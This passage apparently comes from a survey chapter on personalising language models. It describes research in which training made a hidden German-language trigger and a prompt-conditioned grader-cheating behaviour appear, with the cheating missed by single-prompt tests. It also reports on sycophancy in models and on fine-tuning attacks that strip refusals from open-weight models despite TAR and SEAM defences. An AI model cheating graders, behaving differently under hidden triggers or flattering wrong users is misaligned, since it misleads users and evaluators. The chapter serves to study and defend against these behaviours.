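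Adding clean training data can make a hidden behaviour appear. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered Michael in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

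One proposed explanation is based on a simple regression. In the first dataset, the number task and the name Michael always appeared together, so training could link German to the task. The ordinary lists had the same task without the influence of German, so the name became the better explanation. The model therefore learned to respond to the name even in conversations unrelated to numbers.

The same effect occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on a task's grading criteria, under a system prompt that asked for cheating. When clean examples under an ordinary prompt made up 80% of the data, misaligned answers under the cheating prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. They did not increase under the ordinary prompt, so a test using only that prompt would have missed the problem.

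Preference data from many source users could have a similar structure, because one user's pairs may share a name, topic or style of prompt that the others lack. The experiments did not cover preference pairs or meta-training, so it is not known whether the effect occurs there. If it does, checking each user's data separately would be unreliable, and the developer would have to test the model trained on the full mixture, using prompts that contain the features specific to each user's data.

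Bad examples in a prompt can also affect unrelated answers. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that this depends on the model and on how the prompt presents the examples. Harmful answers caused broader misbehaviour when presented as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult. A prompt that includes a reader's preference pairs should therefore present them as evidence of the reader's taste.

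### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

A policy that follows a person's preferences too literally may stop correcting their mistakes, a form of excessive agreement that researchers call *sycophancy*. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 14 models agreed with a user when the situation called for correction or qualification. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

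Preference labels were a weaker source of sycophancy. In three large datasets, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points. The margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. A few labels from someone who likes to hear that they are right could therefore teach a model to agree with them, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the labels in these datasets.

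Warmth and factual agreement need separate tests. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalisation made seven of nine models more emotionally supportive when judging personal conflicts, but did not systematically change whom they blamed. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles increased agreement with users in some models but not all. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant accepts false facts, confirms memories it does not have, or goes along with exaggerated value claims.

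One way to prevent such behaviour is to set thresholds, as in Agnihotri's method, for requirements that stay fixed while the personal objective changes:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r_u] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c_k] \ge b_k \;\text{ for every } k.$$

The reward $r_u$ depends on the user, but the requirements $c_k$ and their minimum levels $b_k$ are the same for everyone. The requirements could cover factual accuracy, refusing harmful requests, correcting mistaken claims and not inventing memories. Length, tone and the order of information can vary between users. A summary for a reader who always sides with the author of a post may put the outcome first, but it should not change who it says caused the argument.

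A simple check is to ask the same factual question using preference pairs or profiles from two readers. The answers may differ in style but should give the same facts. When a task requires correction, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest restricting, rewriting or omitting the user's profile.

### When preferences change

A policy can fit a reader's old labels well and still be wrong about what the reader wants now. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate related preferences before and after planned events. After 17.5% of the events, at least two of six ratings had moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale. Deleting every old label would still waste useful data, because most preferences persist. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 records of users' interests and found that 77% grew stronger through repeated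 activity while 13% faded.

The simplest response to a change is to drop old pairs and refit the policy. The developer can start each refit from the same meta-trained model, as Hejna and Sadigh did for their robot. But the developer has to choose a cut-off that is recent enough to exclude outdated labels and early enough to leave sufficient data.

Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) keeps all the pairs but gives older ones less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply the loss for each pair by a factor that depends on its age:

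$$L_{\text{NS-DPO}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma(\beta h_i).$$

$T$ is the present, $t_i$ is when the person labelled the pair, $h_i$ is the usual DPO difference in log-ratios, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the newest pair has a weight of 1, and a pair 14 steps older has a weight of 0.49. With $\gamma = 1$, the loss is ordinary DPO.

Son and colleagues simulated changing preferences by switching between reward models or gradually shifting from one country's survey answers to another's. NS-DPO predicted current preferences up to 20 points better than DPO when most of the labels had changed recently. The two methods did equally well when preferences didn't change. In a smaller synthetic test, training on only recent pairs eventually matched NS-DPO but took more steps.

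Discounting reduces statistical precision, which is a problem when labels are scarce. With $\gamma = 0.95$, fifty pairs collected one step at a time give about the same precision as 33 equally weighted pairs. The language-model tests used at least 10,000 training pairs, so they do not show whether the method helps with fifty.

Replacing the pairs in a prompt is quicker because it requires no training, but adding dates to old information may not be enough. Son and colleagues added the time of each label to the prompts during DPO training, and it did not meaningfully help. In *HorizonBench*, Li and colleagues tested 25 models on six months of simulated conversation in which life events changed the user's preferences. The best model chose the right answer from five options 52.8% of the time, and every model chose outdated preferences more often than it would have if its errors were spread evenly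 across the wrong options. Li and colleagues made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models had answered wrongly without the conversation history.

Finding the relevant conversation did not solve the problem because the user had mentioned the event without stating the new preference. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points for two of the newest models. An assistant should therefore ask for a new comparison or a direct statement when a preference has probably changed. Time-weighting is more useful when preferences drift gradually and the user keeps supplying labels.

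### Using meta-learning to resist harmful fine-tuning

The methods so far make adaptation easier. Developers of *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and train, sometimes want to make one kind of adaptation harder, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes a defence called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which uses the meta-learning cycle in reverse:

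1. Copy the model and simulate several steps of harmful fine-tuning.
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. Change the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would produce a less harmful copy.

In the earlier notation, the outer loop seeks

$$\theta_{\text{resistant}} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_a L_{\text{harm}}\big(A(\theta, D_a)\big),$$

where $D_a$ is the data for simulated attack $a$ and $L_{\text{harm}}$ measures harmful behaviour after it. TAR therefore looks for weights from which harmful training makes little progress. The developer also has to preserve useful abilities, since a model that only wrote nonsense would score well on this measure. Another defence, SEAM, links harmful and useful behaviour so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general performance.

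These defences have held up less well than their developers first reported. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testing found that the best resisted only several hundred. The 2026 study of TAR and SEAM also found that simple attacks could defeat current defences. As with any meta-training, the benefit may not extend to kinds of fine-tuning the developer did not simulate.

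Several hundred steps is a small obstacle, since Lin and colleagues' 200-step adaptation of BLOOM took only half an hour. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore assume that someone with modest computing resources could remove its refusals.
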